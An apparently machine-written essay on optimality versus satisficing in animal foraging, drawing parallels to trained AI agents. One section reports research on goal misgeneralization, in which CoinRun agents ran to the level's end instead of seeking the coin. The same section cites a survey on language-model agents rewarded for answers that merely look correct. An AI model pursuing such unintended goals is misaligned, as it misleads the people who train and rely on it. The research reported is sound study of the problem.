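In 1992 the ecologist David Ward proposed satisficing as an alternative to optimal foraging theory, which he thought lacked competitors. Carmel and Ben-Haim (2005) develop this complaint in *Info-Gap Robust-Satisficing Model of Foraging Behavior*, arguing that when an optimality model fails, biologists add a factor that makes the predictions fit and rarely consider that the animal might not be optimizing. Ward also argued that an animal short of time or information could do better by using a quick rule than by searching for the optimum. He cited a study of ground squirrels in which only 63% foraged optimally, even though those that didn't had lower reproductive success.

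Nonacs and Dill replied in 1993 that optimization is a way of building models that biologists can test against each other. Their own ant experiment had rejected two optimality models in favor of a third. They argued that satisficing offers nothing comparable. If it means doing enough to survive and reproduce, every living animal has satisficing ancestors, and any rate of feeding chicks is satisfactory as long as none of them starve. If it means using a good rule under a time limit, the rule is the optimum for that limit. Animals with a better rule should replace those that use a poor one. They also asked whether the squirrels' behavior would still be credited to satisficing if 99% of them foraged optimally.

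This reply is strong against anyone who calls behavior satisficing without specifying the threshold, but it doesn't work against a threshold fixed in advance. The homeowner with a threshold of 15,000 should accept an offer of 16,000 on the first day, whether offers will come for five days or fifty. With fifty days, an optimizer should hold out for more than 19,600. A researcher could estimate a seller's threshold from one set of sales and use it to predict another, and the prediction could easily fail. But if the researcher lets the aspiration level rise and fall without saying how, as Simon's looser description allows, the reply applies again.

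The claim that a good rule is optimal under some limit has a similar weakness. Suppose the homeowner has no deadline but loses 1,250 dollars for each day of waiting. The optimal policy is to accept the first offer above 15,000, which is what the satisficer does. A researcher who saw only the sales could describe the seller as a satisficer or as an optimizer with a waiting cost of 1,250 dollars a day. If the researcher can choose whatever cost makes the behavior optimal, no sale will count against optimization. The claim would be testable if the researcher measured the cost separately.

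### A satisficing model that could fail

Carmel and Ben-Haim accepted the demand for testable predictions. In their model, an animal needs a minimum amount of energy and has uncertain estimates of how much each patch will provide. It prefers the choice that allows the largest percentage error in those estimates while still providing the minimum.

Suppose an animal expects 2 joules per minute where it is and 3 in another patch, that moving uses 20 joules, and that an hour of foraging remains. Moving should bring in a net 160 joules and staying 120, so an animal that maximizes energy moves. But if the animal needs only 30 joules, staying meets its needs even if the patch provides 75% less than expected. Moving can tolerate a shortfall of 72%, because the animal also has to recover the energy used in moving. The model therefore predicts that it will stay. An animal that needs 90 joules should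 move, because staying can tolerate a shortfall of 25% and moving can tolerate 39%.

Carmel and Ben-Haim said beforehand that if an animal had plenty of time and modest needs, a stay no longer than the theorem predicted would count against their model. In the 26 studies they examined, animals stayed longer than the theorem predicted in 19 and as long as it predicted in four. In the other three, the results contradicted both models.

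This shows that a satisficing model can make refutable predictions, but it is weak evidence that the animals were satisficing. Of the 26 studies, 24 came from Nonacs's survey, which had already found widespread overstaying, and predators or discounting could explain the same result. Carmel and Ben-Haim also couldn't measure how much energy the animals needed. They inferred that it was low because the animals were generally well fed and none died. A better test would vary the animals' needs and see whether needier ones left sooner.

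The model also combines satisficing with optimization. The animal seeks only enough energy but maximizes its margin for error, and Carmel and Ben-Haim themselves describe this as an optimal strategy for reliably getting enough. Nonacs and Dill could fairly call it another optimality model with a different currency.

### What a heuristic adds

Psychologists usually call rules of thumb *heuristics*. Hutchinson and Gigerenzer want to know which information an agent uses, in what order, and when it stops looking. Optimality models typically leave out these details.

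A rule of thumb can predict details of behavior that optimization doesn't. Paper wasps build nests out of hexagonal cells, and observers have seen only 18 arrangements in nests of up to 15 cells. If wasps were only saving material, 155 arrangements would be equally good. A simple rule, that wasps add each new cell where the combined age of the existing walls is greatest, explains 17 of the 18, and a small error in following the rule could explain the other.

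Simple rules can also be more accurate than complicated ones. Take The Best, a rule Gigerenzer studied, judges which of two German cities is larger by checking clues such as whether each has a team in the top football league. It starts with the most reliable clue, decides on the first one that distinguishes the cities, and ignores the rest. On this task it was about as accurate as, or more accurate than, multiple regression, a standard statistical method that weighs all the clues together. With few cities to learn from, a method with many adjustable numbers tends to fit accidents of the sample. Hutchinson and Gigerenzer concede that they haven't tested every complex alternative and that how good a heuristic is depends on the environment.

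Hutchinson and Gigerenzer don't reject optimality models altogether. Such models can show which information is worth using, provide a standard for judging a heuristic, and reveal errors that hint at the rule behind the behavior. For example, ants heading home after a winding trip make systematic errors in direction, which led researchers to propose that ants average the angles of their outward steps, weighted by distance. Hutchinson and Gigerenzer also grant that ignoring the underlying rule usually works well enough for behavioral ecologists, who mostly want to predict the rough pattern of behavior.

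### Charging for computation

*Resource-rational analysis* is a compromise between the two sides. It looks for the best procedure an agent could use, after subtracting the cost of using it:

$$h^* = \arg\max_h \left(\mathbb{E}[U_h] - C_h\right).$$

Here $h$ is a decision procedure, $\mathbb{E}[U_h]$ is the average value of the choices it leads to, and $C_h$ is the cost of the time, memory and computation it uses. A schedule of daily acceptance prices earns the homeowner 76 dollars more than the best single threshold. If working out and following the schedule takes more than 76 dollars' worth of extra effort, the single threshold is the better procedure.

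Simon noted in 1955 that if people could measure the effort of finding alternatives in the same units as the payoff, there would be an optimal amount of searching. But he argued that organisms generally don't know how much effort the search takes. Deciding how much to calculate also requires a calculation, which might be harder than the original problem.

Resource-rational analysis can avoid this difficulty if selection or learning has already found a good procedure, so that the agent doesn't have to choose one. It then predicts how behavior should change as time or computation becomes scarcer. *Human foraging strategies flexibly adapt to resource distribution and time constraints* (Simonelli, Nuzzi and colleagues, 2025) describes an earlier experiment in which people under time pressure earned less, paid less attention to differences in reward, and explored less when they were uncertain.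 This fits a switch to procedures that need less time or computation. But researchers have to estimate the limits on time and computation independently of the behavior they are explaining, or resource-rational analysis will be as hard to refute as the claim that every rule is optimal under some limit.

### Where training runs out of pressure

Trained neural networks also have limited computation. A typical network does the same amount of arithmetic at each step, however hard the decision is, so it may be unable to solve a long problem exactly. Programs that search ahead and language models that reason in writing can use more computation on hard problems. An animal has to spend energy on its neurons, whereas a network usually has a cap on computation and normally gets no extra reward for staying below it. Engineers can add such a reward or penalty, for example by subtracting points for long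 reasoning.

Training can also stop short of the best behavior because the reward *saturates*, meaning that better behavior no longer earns more reward. Suppose a network learns to write programs and gets 1 point for each program that gives the right answer within a second, and 0 otherwise. A program that takes 0.9 seconds earns as much as one that takes 0.1. Once the network reliably writes programs that pass, the return $G$ equals the baseline $b$, so the factor $(G - b)$ in the update rule is zero and training no longer pushes the network toward faster programs.

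This network is optimal by its training reward. To an engineer who wanted fast programs, it looks like a satisficer, but the threshold is in the reward and needn't be anywhere in the network. (Whether satisficing would make an agent less likely to seek power is a separate question.)

Pressure can be weak even when it isn't zero. If the slower programs time out once in a hundred runs, they earn an average of 0.99 points instead of 1, and it takes about 400 runs of each kind of program to detect the difference at two standard errors. A rule that works nearly all the time can therefore last through a lot of training.

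The networks that learned to predict coin flips almost perfectly were trained on a loss that doesn't saturate in this way, since any improvement in the predicted probabilities lowers the average loss. The Gemma 2 language models had no such training on bandit problems, and they settled on the best button found so far. That rule of thumb does well only if a good button turns up early.

Even an agent that forages almost optimally may be using a simple rule. The patches in the experiment by Wispinski and colleagues darkened as they ran out, so an agent could do fairly well by leaving whenever a patch reached a certain shade of gray. The agents stayed longer when the patches were farther apart, which a single shade can't explain, but they could have used a darker shade for longer trips. To test this, researchers could change how shade corresponds to reward, without retraining the agents, and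 see whether the agents still left at the same shade.

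## What agents do in situations unlike those that shaped them

Suppose Wispinski and colleagues had reversed the colors of their patches after training, so that fresh ones were black. Two agents with identical training scores could then behave very differently. An agent that tracked the reward would forage as well as before, but one that had learned to leave dark patches would leave every fresh patch as soon as it arrived.

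### Rules that training can't tell apart

Let $p(x)$ be the share of training that an agent spends in situation $x$, and let $v(x)$ be how well a particular rule does there. The rule's average score is

$$J = \sum_x p(x)\,v(x).$$

If a situation never comes up in training, $p(x)$ is zero, and what the rule would do there has no effect on its score. Suppose a complete rule consists of 20 yes-or-no decisions, and training involves only 15 of them. For any set of answers to those 15, 32 complete rules give the same answers and get the same score, so more training of the same kind can't distinguish between them. Rare situations affect the score only slightly. If $v(x)$ is always between 0 and 1, behavior in situations that make up 1% of training can change the score by at most 0.01.

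The agent will still act in the five untested cases. In a neural network, the same weights that training adjusted in familiar situations also produce the behavior in unfamiliar ones, so that behavior depends on the network's design and the details of its training.

The same problem arises with natural selection. Stevens, in *The Evolutionary Biology of Decision Making*, points out that selection acts on a decision process only through its outcomes, and that different processes can lead to the same action. Stevens also explains that an animal can cope with a situation that neither it nor its ancestors have met by imagining the outcome of each option and comparing it with a goal before acting. An optimality model should work in a new situation if the agent does this well and has the goal the modeler assumed. Otherwise the model will be right only if one of the agent's old rules happens to give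 the best answer there too.

### Blue jays and the larger reward

Given a choice between a small reward soon and a larger one later, animals commonly take the small one, even when waiting would bring more food in the long run. Yet they readily stay longer in a patch when travel between patches takes longer. *The Adaptive Nature of Impulsivity* (Stevens and Stephens, 2010) describes a 2001 experiment in which Stephens and Anderson gave blue jays both kinds of problem, with matching amounts and times.

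In the choice task, a jay waited for a fixed interval and then chose between two pellets after a short delay and four after a longer one. In the patch task, it waited for the same interval, hopped to a feeding perch and got two pellets after the short delay. It could then stay for two more or leave and start again. Always leaving yielded the same food in the same time as always choosing the small reward, and always staying did as well as always choosing the large one. The small reward came after 5 or 50 seconds, the large one after 60 or 90, and the interval lasted 30, 60 or 90 seconds, which makes 12 versions of each task (Gomes-Ng, Gray and Cowie, 2024, *Pigeons' (Columba livia) Intertemporal Choice in Binary-Choice and Patch-Leaving Contexts*).

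In the patch task, the jays roughly followed the long-run rate of food, staying when that brought more and leaving when it brought less. In the choice task, they responded only weakly to the long-run rate and often took the small reward when the large one was better. Stephens (2008) adds in *Decision ecology* that the birds that made this mistake stayed in the matching patch task.

Stephens and Anderson suggested that the jays were using one short-sighted rule in both tasks: choose whatever brings food at the higher rate, counting only the time from the choice to the next food. To see why this works in a patch, let $\tau$ be the interval, $t_1$ the delay before the first food $B_1$, and $t_2$ the extra delay before the second food $B_2$. Staying is better in the long run if

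$$\frac{B_1 + B_2}{\tau + t_1 + t_2} > \frac{B_1}{\tau + t_1}, \quad\text{which simplifies to}\quad \frac{B_2}{t_2} > \frac{B_1}{\tau + t_1}.$$

The second inequality compares the rates of food up to the next delivery if the jay stays and if it leaves. A jay following the short-sighted rule makes the same comparison, so in a patch it always chooses the better option. In the choice task, the interval comes after the food, so the rule doesn't count it. The table shows pellets per minute for the version with a 90-second interval and delays of 5 and 60 seconds.

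| | Small reward, or leaving | Large reward, or staying |
|---|---|---|
| Long-run rate in both tasks | 1.26 | 1.60 |
| Rates the rule compares in the patch task | 1.26 | 2.18 |
| Rates the rule compares in the choice task | 24 | 4 |

Across all 12 versions, a jay that followed the rule exactly would choose the worse option in three versions of the choice task and in no version of the patch task.

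A short-sighted rule may even be better than a far-sighted one for an animal that judges time imprecisely. Stevens and Stephens point out that 3 seconds is easier to tell from 5 than 11 is from 13, so adding the same interval to both delays makes mistakes more likely. They are more doubtful that the jays discounted later food because something might interrupt the wait. To explain the jays' choices, interruptions would have to be much more common than they probably are in nature, and experiments that added interruptions didn't make birds or people more impatient.

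The simplest version of the short-sighted rule did badly in a later test, though. In *Choice and context*, Stephens and McLinn (2003) found that one simple rule couldn't account for the jays' behavior in both situations. In a new patch task, as Gomes-Ng and colleagues describe it, the jays first got four pellets, then chose between waiting briefly for two more and leaving, which led to another four after a longer delay. Their options at that point were the same as in the choice task, but the jays were much more patient. So the difference in behavior between the tasks is better established than the explanation for it.

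Other species have also chosen differently in foraging and choice tasks, though not in every study. Carter and colleagues (2015), in *Reassessing intertemporal choice*, found that people chose closer to the optimum in a foraging task than in a choice task, but a 2018 study found no difference. Gomes-Ng and colleagues found that six pigeons tended to stay in the patch even when staying brought the smaller reward or took more effort, which suggests that a bias toward staying can look like patience in tasks where staying brings more food.

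Suter, Radford and Houston (2026), in *Self-control*, argue that short waits needn't be mistakes. They estimate that marmosets take 8 seconds to eat a small reward and 18 seconds to eat one three times as large. Their model therefore predicts that a marmoset should wait at most about 6 seconds for the large reward. Real marmosets waited about 14 seconds. But the model leaves out the interval between trials, because many animals seem to ignore it. If the interval is included and lasts 30 seconds, a marmoset maximizing food per minute should wait up to about 66 seconds. The short waits look optimal only if the modeler assumes that the animal ignores the interval, which is the behavior that needs explaining.

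### Rules for a world that changes slowly

Fawcett, Fallenstein and colleagues (2014), in *The evolution of decision rules in complex environments*, apply a similar argument to many apparently irrational behaviors. In nature, conditions vary but tend to persist, so a good day usually follows another good day. Laboratory experiments often remove this pattern, and a rule that exploits it then produces errors.

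In one of their examples, an animal must survive for many days before it can breed. Suppose it needs to survive 50 days, and half of all seasons are dangerous throughout while the other half are safe. A bold animal has a 99.5% chance of surviving each day in a safe season and an 80% chance in a dangerous one. A cautious animal eats less but hides better, so its chances are 99% and 90%. Averaged over both kinds of season, the cautious animal is more likely to survive any single day (94.5% against 89.75%). But the bold animal has a 39% chance of reaching breeding age, and the cautious one only 31%. Both will almost certainly die in a dangerous season, so their chances of breeding depend almost entirely on how well they survive a safe one.

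If an experimenter made danger vary at random from day to day, the cautious animal would be about 13 times as likely as the bold one to survive the 50 days. The bold animal would seem to badly underestimate the risk in that experiment, even though its rule was better in the environment where it evolved.

Fawcett and colleagues explain contrast effects in a similar way. Honeybees that have learned to expect a 50% sugar solution abandon a 20% solution sooner than bees that have only ever had the 20% solution. When conditions fluctuate unpredictably, past conditions can help an animal predict how they will change, but in the usual experiment past conditions have no predictive value.

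This kind of explanation is easy to produce after the fact, because a biologist can usually find some environment in which a strange behavior would have been sensible. Fawcett and colleagues acknowledge this and ask for models that predict where each bias should be strongest. They expect many biases to be stronger in species from strongly fluctuating environments, and suggest testing such ideas by letting fruit flies or other short-lived animals evolve under different patterns of environmental change.

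### Mayflies on asphalt

Some animals make much more harmful mistakes outside the laboratory. Mayflies develop in water, and the short-lived adults have little time to find it and lay their eggs. They recognize water by the horizontally polarized light it reflects, whose waves vibrate mostly from side to side. Dry asphalt reflects such light too, and mayflies lay large numbers of eggs on roads, where the eggs die. In 1998 Kriska, Horváth and Andrikovics showed that shiny black plastic, which polarizes light like water, attracts mayflies, while shiny white plastic and aluminum foil don't.

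In what biologists call an *ecological trap*, an animal prefers a place where it does badly because the cue it relies on no longer indicates a good one. Some mayflies lay their eggs on roads, though an optimality model that counted surviving offspring would predict that none do. Before there were roads, mayflies that looked for polarized light would usually have laid their eggs in the same places as mayflies that somehow checked for water, so there was little selection for checking.

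### An agent that ran past the coin

CoinRun is a simple video game in which the player starts at the left of a level, avoids monsters and obstacles, and tries to reach a coin. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) trained agents on levels where the coin was always at the right-hand end, and rewarded them only for getting it. When the researchers then moved the coin to random places, the agents still handled the obstacles competently but generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level.

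Langosco and colleagues call this *goal misgeneralization*, meaning that the agent keeps its skills in a new situation but pursues something other than the intended goal. Falling into pits would have been a different kind of failure. A model with the coin as the goal would have predicted these agents' behavior very well in training but badly afterward, while one with reaching the end as the goal would have worked in both cases.

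The agents picked up some coins because a coin is often on the way. *CoinRun* (2023) reports that an agent with the standard training got the coin in 59.13% of test levels, compared with 55.50% for a baseline agent. The small difference may only reflect better avoidance of monsters and lava, so the first figure alone could give the mistaken impression that the agent usually went for the coin.

When Langosco and colleagues placed the coin at random in just 2% of the training levels, the agents became much better at getting it in the test levels. Shah and colleagues (2022), in *Goal Misgeneralization*, found that agents trained with coins anywhere in the rightmost 20% of a level could find coins anywhere in the level. In mazes, however, Langosco and colleagues found that agents trained to find cheese near the upper right corner kept relying on its location unless the region where it could appear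 during training was quite large.

The agent in *CoinRun* trained on 100,000 levels with varied terrain. This variety helped it learn to handle new obstacles, but the coin was always in the same place, so the agent had no reason to look for it.

In *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025) work out when ordinary training can leave such a mistake in place. They call a level *distinguishing* if an agent could pursue the wrong goal perfectly there and still do badly by the right one. Suppose a fraction $\alpha$ of training levels are distinguishing, the best possible score in a level is 1, and training stops at any policy whose average score is within $\varepsilon$ of the best. If $\alpha \le \varepsilon$, a policy that pursues the wrong goal everywhere can be good enough for training to stop, because it loses at most 1 point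 in each distinguishing level and so at most $\alpha$ on average.

In CoinRun, if an agent that ignores the coin still gets it by accident 55% of the time, placing the coin randomly in 2% of levels lowers its average score by only about 0.9%. Training that stopped within 1% of the best score could therefore leave the agent still ignoring the coin. But the agents that Langosco and colleagues trained on such levels learned to go for the coin much more often, so the theorem shows only that misgeneralization is possible under these conditions, not that it is likely.

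Abdel Sadek and colleagues propose training more on the levels where the agent falls furthest short of the best possible score. An agent that ignores the coin will then keep meeting levels where doing so greatly lowers its score. The researchers prove that if such training gets within $\varepsilon$ of its own optimum, the agent will be within $\varepsilon$ of the best score under any mix of the available levels. The proof assumes that the designers can generate levels that distinguish the intended goal from other goals, and can reward the agent correctly in them. In the researchers' experiments, agents trained with existing versions of the method misgeneralized less than agents trained the ordinary way, though they sometimes still did.

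### Which general rule survives

Varied training eliminates rules because each new kind of situation lowers the score of any rule that does badly in it. Putting the coin in random places eliminates "run to the right-hand end" but not "go to the coin", "go to whatever ends the level" or "do whatever earns points", because touching the coin satisfies all three. The remaining goals make up what some researchers call the training-compatible goal set. "Do whatever earns points" would also survive training on many other games, which is one reason to suspect that varied training might favor it.

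When several rules fit an agent's training equally well, which one it learns can depend on details that have nothing to do with the reward. Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to find a yellow line in a maze, then offered it a choice between a yellow gem and a red line. "Find yellow things" and "find lines" both fitted the training perfectly, so a model based on the reward couldn't have predicted the choice. The agent went for the gem 89% of the time, generalizing by color. *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning* (Brown and Young, 2026) found that shape generally mattered more than color in a later set of mazes.

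Brown and Young trained 108 agents to find objects such as a red cross, some with one goal and some with two in succession. They then offered each agent 276 pairs of objects, many of which it had never seen. Although training had never required them to choose between objects, the agents had fairly consistent preferences. Scores fitted to some of the pairs correctly predicted, for about 90% of the others, which object an agent would choose more often.

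The order of training also mattered. Agents still valued features of their first goal after training moved on to another. If the two goals shared a feature, such as both being red, the agents learned to value the second goal's other feature much less than they otherwise would have. Two agents could therefore do equally well on their latest task but make different choices in a new one because of their earlier training. Brown and Young could predict many of these choices with a simple model of how training changes the value an agent puts on each feature. That model requires the agent's whole training history, which an optimality model leaves out.

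These were small networks in simple mazes, so the percentages don't carry over to large language models. *Trustworthy Agentic AI* (2026), a survey, argues that language-model agents face a similar risk, because training on feedback may reward answers that merely look correct, and a small error in what an agent pursues can affect many later actions in a long task. Rewarding answers that only look correct is partly a fault in the reward, whereas the reward in CoinRun was correct. Training can also reward each step of an agent's reasoning, but according to the survey, the evidence for this method comes mainly from mathematics and doesn't show that it would catch an agent pursuing the wrong objective over a long task.

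### Checking for variation

Before using an optimality model in a new situation, a modeler should ask which feature has changed and whether selection or training exposed the agent to enough variation in that feature. The variation must also have affected the agent's score, or it won't have eliminated any rules.

Travel time between patches passes this test. It varies within an animal's life and must have varied for its ancestors, and a forager that ignored it would have lost food. This may be why longer trips lead to longer stays in nearly every species that biologists have tested. The foraging agents of Wispinski and colleagues also pass, because their training covered the range of distances in their tests. The mayflies fail because hardly anything in their evolutionary past looked like water without being water. The first CoinRun agents also fail, despite the variety of their levels.

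The test is much easier to apply to machines than to animals. Engineers can look through the training data or generate levels in which the coin moves. Biologists have to infer which environments an animal's ancestors lived in, and should do so before they see how the animal behaves.

If the agent fails the test, the best first guess is that it will keep using whatever rule worked before, but researchers have to find out what that rule was. In CoinRun, the agent's behavior fit both "move right" and "go to the wall at the end". Langosco and colleagues told these rules apart by letting the agent pass through the wall. It kept going right all 114 times it got there, although the part of the network that estimated future reward gave its highest values just before the wall.

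## How to test an optimality claim

A biologist whose optimality model fails to predict an animal's behavior can change the currency, add a constraint, or look for a past environment in which the behavior would have been best. Critics argue that with so many ways to explain a failure, nothing an animal did could count against the claim that it behaves optimally.

### The charge that optimality models can't lose

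Gould and Lewontin (1979), in *The Spandrels of San Marco and the Panglossian Paradigm*, introduced this argument with an example from architecture. A spandrel is the tapering triangular space between two arches that support a dome. A dome on rounded arches always has spandrels, and the artists who decorated St. Mark's Cathedral in Venice designed mosaics to fit them. The mosaics fit so well that a visitor might think the builders had made the spaces to hold them. Gould and Lewontin thought biologists often made the same mistake by assuming that selection had shaped each trait for its present use. They agreed that selection was the most important cause of evolution, but objected that when one adaptive explanation failed, biologists simply looked for another.

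In a 1976 study, Barash put a stuffed male bluebird near two nests while the resident males were away, once before the females had laid eggs and twice afterward. When the males returned, they attacked the stuffed bird and, to a lesser extent, their own mates. They did this much more the first time than later. Barash reasoned that a male has more to lose from a rival before his mate lays her eggs. But the males might just have learned that the stuffed bird was harmless. Barash didn't test this, which he could have done by showing some males the stuffed bird for the first time after the eggs were laid.

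Morton and colleagues repeated the experiment with a related species and found that males never became aggressive toward their mates. They suggested that replacement mates might be scarcer in that species, so a male that drove his mate away would risk not finding another. They concluded that both results were consistent with evolutionary theory. Gould and Lewontin asked what good a theory is if it "cannot fail in careful study".

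Some of the objections in *Eight reasons why optimal foraging theory is a complete waste of time* (Pierce and Ollason, 1987) concern what selection maximizes. A model based on energy per minute treats feeding as a separate activity. But a bird that watches for hawks while it feeds gets less food than it could, so Pierce and Ollason saw no reason to expect selection to maximize feeding alone. They argued that redefining the activity as feeding while avoiding predators would be circular, because biologists can identify such activities only by looking for something the animal seems to maximize. They also denied that evolution solves problems, because the ancestors of the eye did different jobs from the modern eye, and each change in the animal changed what would help it next.

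Optimality claims are also hard to test. If an animal's behavior doesn't match the model, the biologist may have been wrong about what the behavior is for. The behavior may be for something else even if it does match, since any given behavior serves some function perfectly and fails to serve many others perfectly.

Pierce and Ollason's remaining reasons mostly concern the quality of the tests. They complained that researchers looked for agreement with their models, which makes a model more likely to pass when the data are poor. Suppose birds stay 10 seconds longer on average than a model predicts, and the lengths of single visits have a standard deviation of 40 seconds. With 20 visits, the margin of error is about 19 seconds, so the test will usually find no significant difference and the model will seem to pass. The model will almost certainly fail with 400 visits, because the margin is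 then about 4 seconds.

They also criticized Cowie's experiment on great tits, in which the predictions fitted well once the model included the energy the birds spent travelling and searching. Cowie accepted the improved fit as evidence that the birds foraged optimally, but they argued that he should have gone on to measure this energy experimentally. They compared such repairs to the extra circles that astronomers once added to planetary orbits to save the theory that the planets circled the Earth.

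### What the replies establish

John Maynard Smith, who helped develop optimality models in biology, had accepted part of this criticism in 1978. He wrote that biologists have to assume optimality but can test whether a behavior serves a specific function. In 1990 he and Parker wrote that the models are a way to test biologists' understanding of constraints and aren't meant to show that selection produces optimal solutions. The ant experiment by Nonacs and Dill fits this description. They assumed that the colonies were choosing well and tested whether they were choosing calories or growth.

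This is a good reply for a biologist who wants to know what ants value. An entry in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy distinguishes beliefs about nature from beliefs about how to study it, and *Optimality Modeling in a Suboptimal World* argues that biologists can use optimality models without believing that selection is the only important influence on evolution. But Pierce and Ollason pointed out that if biologists can't test the assumption of optimality, no experiment gives evidence that animals forage optimally. Anyone who wants to predict what a new agent will do needs the assumption to be at least roughly true.

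Stearns and Schmid-Hempel answered Pierce and Ollason in *Evolutionary insights should not be wasted* (1987). They argued that fitness has a definite technical meaning within each model, so it is rarely circular, and that modelers understood constraints much better than their critics allowed. They agreed only toward the end of Pierce and Ollason's list of criticisms, which deals with actual studies of foraging.

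The argument about separate activities counts against a model that includes only food when the animal also faces danger, but not against one that includes both, as the model of colony growth did. The growth model wasn't circular either, because it rested on separate measurements of growth. The history of the eye shows that selection needn't have led toward today's optimum all along, but a model of present behavior requires only that selection has favored the best of the alternatives available recently.

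Critics are right that the bare claim that an animal is maximizing something can't be tested, but a model with a stated currency and stated constraints can be, since the ants' choices did count against the calorie model. The complaints about the quality of tests were largely justified, and two writers who thought optimality models too important to test badly later supported those complaints.

### Testing whether selection is enough

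In *Optimality Models and the Test of Adaptationism*, Orzack and Sober (1994) separated the claim that selection had an important influence on a trait from the much stronger claim that selection alone is enough to explain the trait and that the trait is the best of the available alternatives. If great tits stay longer in a patch after longer trips, that supports the weaker claim. The stronger claim requires the model's quantitative predictions to match the data so closely that adding other causes, such as chance or genetic constraints, wouldn't significantly improve them.

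Orzack and Sober also required each individual's behavior to match the prediction. In the earlier worked example, the best stay is 86 steps. If half the foragers always stayed 62 steps and the other half always stayed 110, the average would be 86, but no forager would ever stay 86 steps.

Among hundreds of tests of optimality models, Orzack and Sober found only two sets of studies that met both requirements. One concerned digger wasps, which either dig their own nests or enter nests that other females have dug. In New Hampshire, the mix of digging and entering matched the model's prediction, and individual wasps didn't differ significantly in their mix, so Orzack and Sober concluded that the behavior there was optimal. This evidence is limited because a female makes only about a dozen of these decisions in her life. Chance alone would make the share of digging vary between wasps with a standard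 deviation of about 14 percentage points, which could hide real differences. The same model failed for a population in Michigan.

The other set of studies used 12 strains of a parasitic wasp, each descended from a single female, and measured the proportion of sons that females produced in different conditions. For most strains, the models correctly predicted the direction in which this proportion changed. But the predicted values were wrong, by amounts that differed between strains. Selection therefore seems to be an important part of the explanation for the wasps' behavior, but not all of it.

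Orzack and Sober also showed that judging a fit by eye is unreliable. Two books said the same data on wasp sex ratios matched the predictions very closely, one of them citing "incredible precision", while a third writer saw "a great deal of scatter". None had said beforehand how large a mismatch would count as a failure.

### A confirmation that fell apart

A precise match between prediction and data can also mislead. Viswanathan, Afanasyev and colleagues (1996), in *Levy flight search patterns of wandering albatrosses*, reported that albatrosses search the ocean in a pattern called a Lévy flight. The searcher moves in straight steps in random directions, and the probability of a long step of length $\ell$ falls off as

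$$p(\ell) \propto \frac{1}{\ell^{1+\alpha}}.$$

The searcher travels in nearly straight lines when $\alpha$ is near 0 and wanders like a grain of pollen in water when $\alpha = 2$. The albatrosses seemed to follow an inverse-square walk, the case in between, where $\alpha = 1$.

The evidence for such a pattern depends heavily on the longest flights. If flights last at least an hour and follow the inverse-square law exactly, one in 10 lasts more than 10 hours and one in 100 lasts more than 100 hours. If the probability instead falls exponentially after the first hour, and one in 10 still lasts more than 10 hours, only about one in 100 billion lasts more than 100 hours.

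The data came from five birds on Bird Island, near South Georgia, that carried salt-water sensors on their legs in 1992. The researchers assumed that a bird landed on the water only to feed, so they counted each run of dry hours as a flight, which gave them 363 flights. On a log-log plot of the number of flights against duration, the points fell roughly on a straight line with the slope of an inverse-square law.

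In 1999 some of the same researchers worked out why selection might favor this pattern. They considered a searcher whose food is sparse and reappears after being eaten. Moving in straight lines quickly takes the searcher away from items it could eat again, while taking only short steps keeps it on the same empty ground. They concluded that $\alpha = 1$ was the best compromise in any number of dimensions. If each item can be eaten only once, straight lines are best. Sims (2015) describes the hypothesis that followed, that natural selection should have produced adaptations for Lévy flights because they can optimize search. Researchers reported the pattern in jellyfish, fish, reptiles, people and fossil trails.

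Both the specific number from theory and the matching number from the wild turned out to be unreliable, although the match had looked like a kind of success that optimality models had rarely had.

*Revisiting Lévy flight search patterns of wandering albatrosses, bumblebees and deer* (Edwards, Phillips and colleagues, 2007) showed that many of the longest "flights" in the 1996 paper included time the birds had spent sitting on their nests. One bird's sensor recorded 46 dry hours at the start of a trip, but satellite data showed that the bird hadn't left the island until hour 41. After the correction, the longest flight fell from 99 hours to 20, and the flight times no longer followed a power law. Neither did new data from 20 birds, with 1,416 flights timed to within ten seconds. Five of the six people who wrote the 1996 paper also helped write the correction.

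Edwards and colleagues also reanalyzed data on deer and bumblebees that the 1999 team had counted as Lévy flights. Many kinds of data tend to look like a straight line on logarithmic axes, so Edwards's team compared how probable the data were under a power law and under an exponential distribution. The two sets of deer data favored the exponential by about 1,700 to 1 and 19 to 1. The deer data recorded how long deer spent cropping and processing food at each site, rather than time spent searching. Neither set of bumblebee data gave convincing support for a power law.

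The pattern may still be real in some birds. Humphries, Weimerskirch and colleagues (2012) revived the claim with better data in *Foraging success of biological Levy flights recorded in situ*. The data came from GPS devices on 88 albatrosses, according to Science News' *Albatross forage with fractal-like flight*. But a bird that follows an inverse-square walk is evidence for the optimality model only if the model has the right optimum.

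### The trouble with the optimum

Levernier, Textor and colleagues (2020), in *Inverse square Lévy walks are not optimal search strategies for d≥2*, found that the 1999 result holds in one dimension but not in two or more. Let $\rho$ be the density of food and $\eta$ the rate at which the searcher finds it. When food is very sparse,

$$\eta \propto \begin{cases} \rho^{\,1-\alpha/2} & \text{in one dimension, } \alpha < 1\\ \rho^{\,\alpha/2} & \text{in one dimension, } \alpha > 1\\ \rho & \text{in two or more dimensions, for every } \alpha. \end{cases}$$

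On a line, $\eta$ falls as $\rho^{0.5}$ for the inverse-square walk ($\alpha = 1$), but as $\rho^{0.75}$ when $\alpha$ is 0.5 or 1.5. Each time food becomes 10,000 times sparser, the inverse-square walk's advantage over the other two grows tenfold. When food is sparse enough, the inverse-square walk therefore has the highest $\eta$ of the three, whatever the other details of the search.

In two dimensions, intake falls by the same proportion for every walk as food gets sparser, so the best walk's advantage stops growing. Which walk is best then depends on details such as the typical step length and how far from its last meal the searcher starts again. Levernier and colleagues could make a broad range of $\alpha$ values optimal by varying these details slightly. The 1999 two-dimensional simulations used only one food density, so they couldn't have revealed the mistake.

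In *Comment on "Inverse Square Lévy Walks are not Optimal Search Strategies"* (2021), Buldyrev, Raposo and colleagues accepted the new formula for how intake depends on density. But they replied that $\alpha = 1$ is still optimal, by an arbitrarily large margin, if the searcher restarts close enough to the item it has just eaten. From there, the edge of the region in which it can detect the item looks like a flat wall. Only movement toward or away from the wall matters, so the problem is effectively one-dimensional.

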